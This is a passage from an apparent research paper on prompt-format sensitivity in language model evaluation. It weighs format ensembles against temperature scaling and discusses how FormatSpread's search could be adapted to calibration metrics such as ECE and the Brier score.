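In daily use, averaging over formats takes extra model runs for every new question, whereas a temperature or a label prior needs them only during fitting. An ensemble therefore has to improve accuracy or ranking, not just lower confidence, to justify those runs.

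A plain average weights every format equally, so the format that scored 4.3% with colons would count as much as the one that scored 82.6% without them. An experimenter could use a few labelled examples to find and drop formats that do no better than guessing, but would have to repeat this check for each model, because good formats for one model are often poor for another.

Sclar and colleagues recommend that researchers who compare models report the range of accuracy over plausible formats. The same practice would suit the ECE, but FormatSpread's search would need changes. It relies on each example being right or wrong, whereas the ECE is defined only for a group of predictions and can be large by chance in a batch of 20. The search would be easier to adapt to the Brier score, which is an average over individual predictions. It would be simpler to fix about ten templates in advance, run them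 all on the whole test set, and report the ECE of each alongside the ECE of their averaged predictions.
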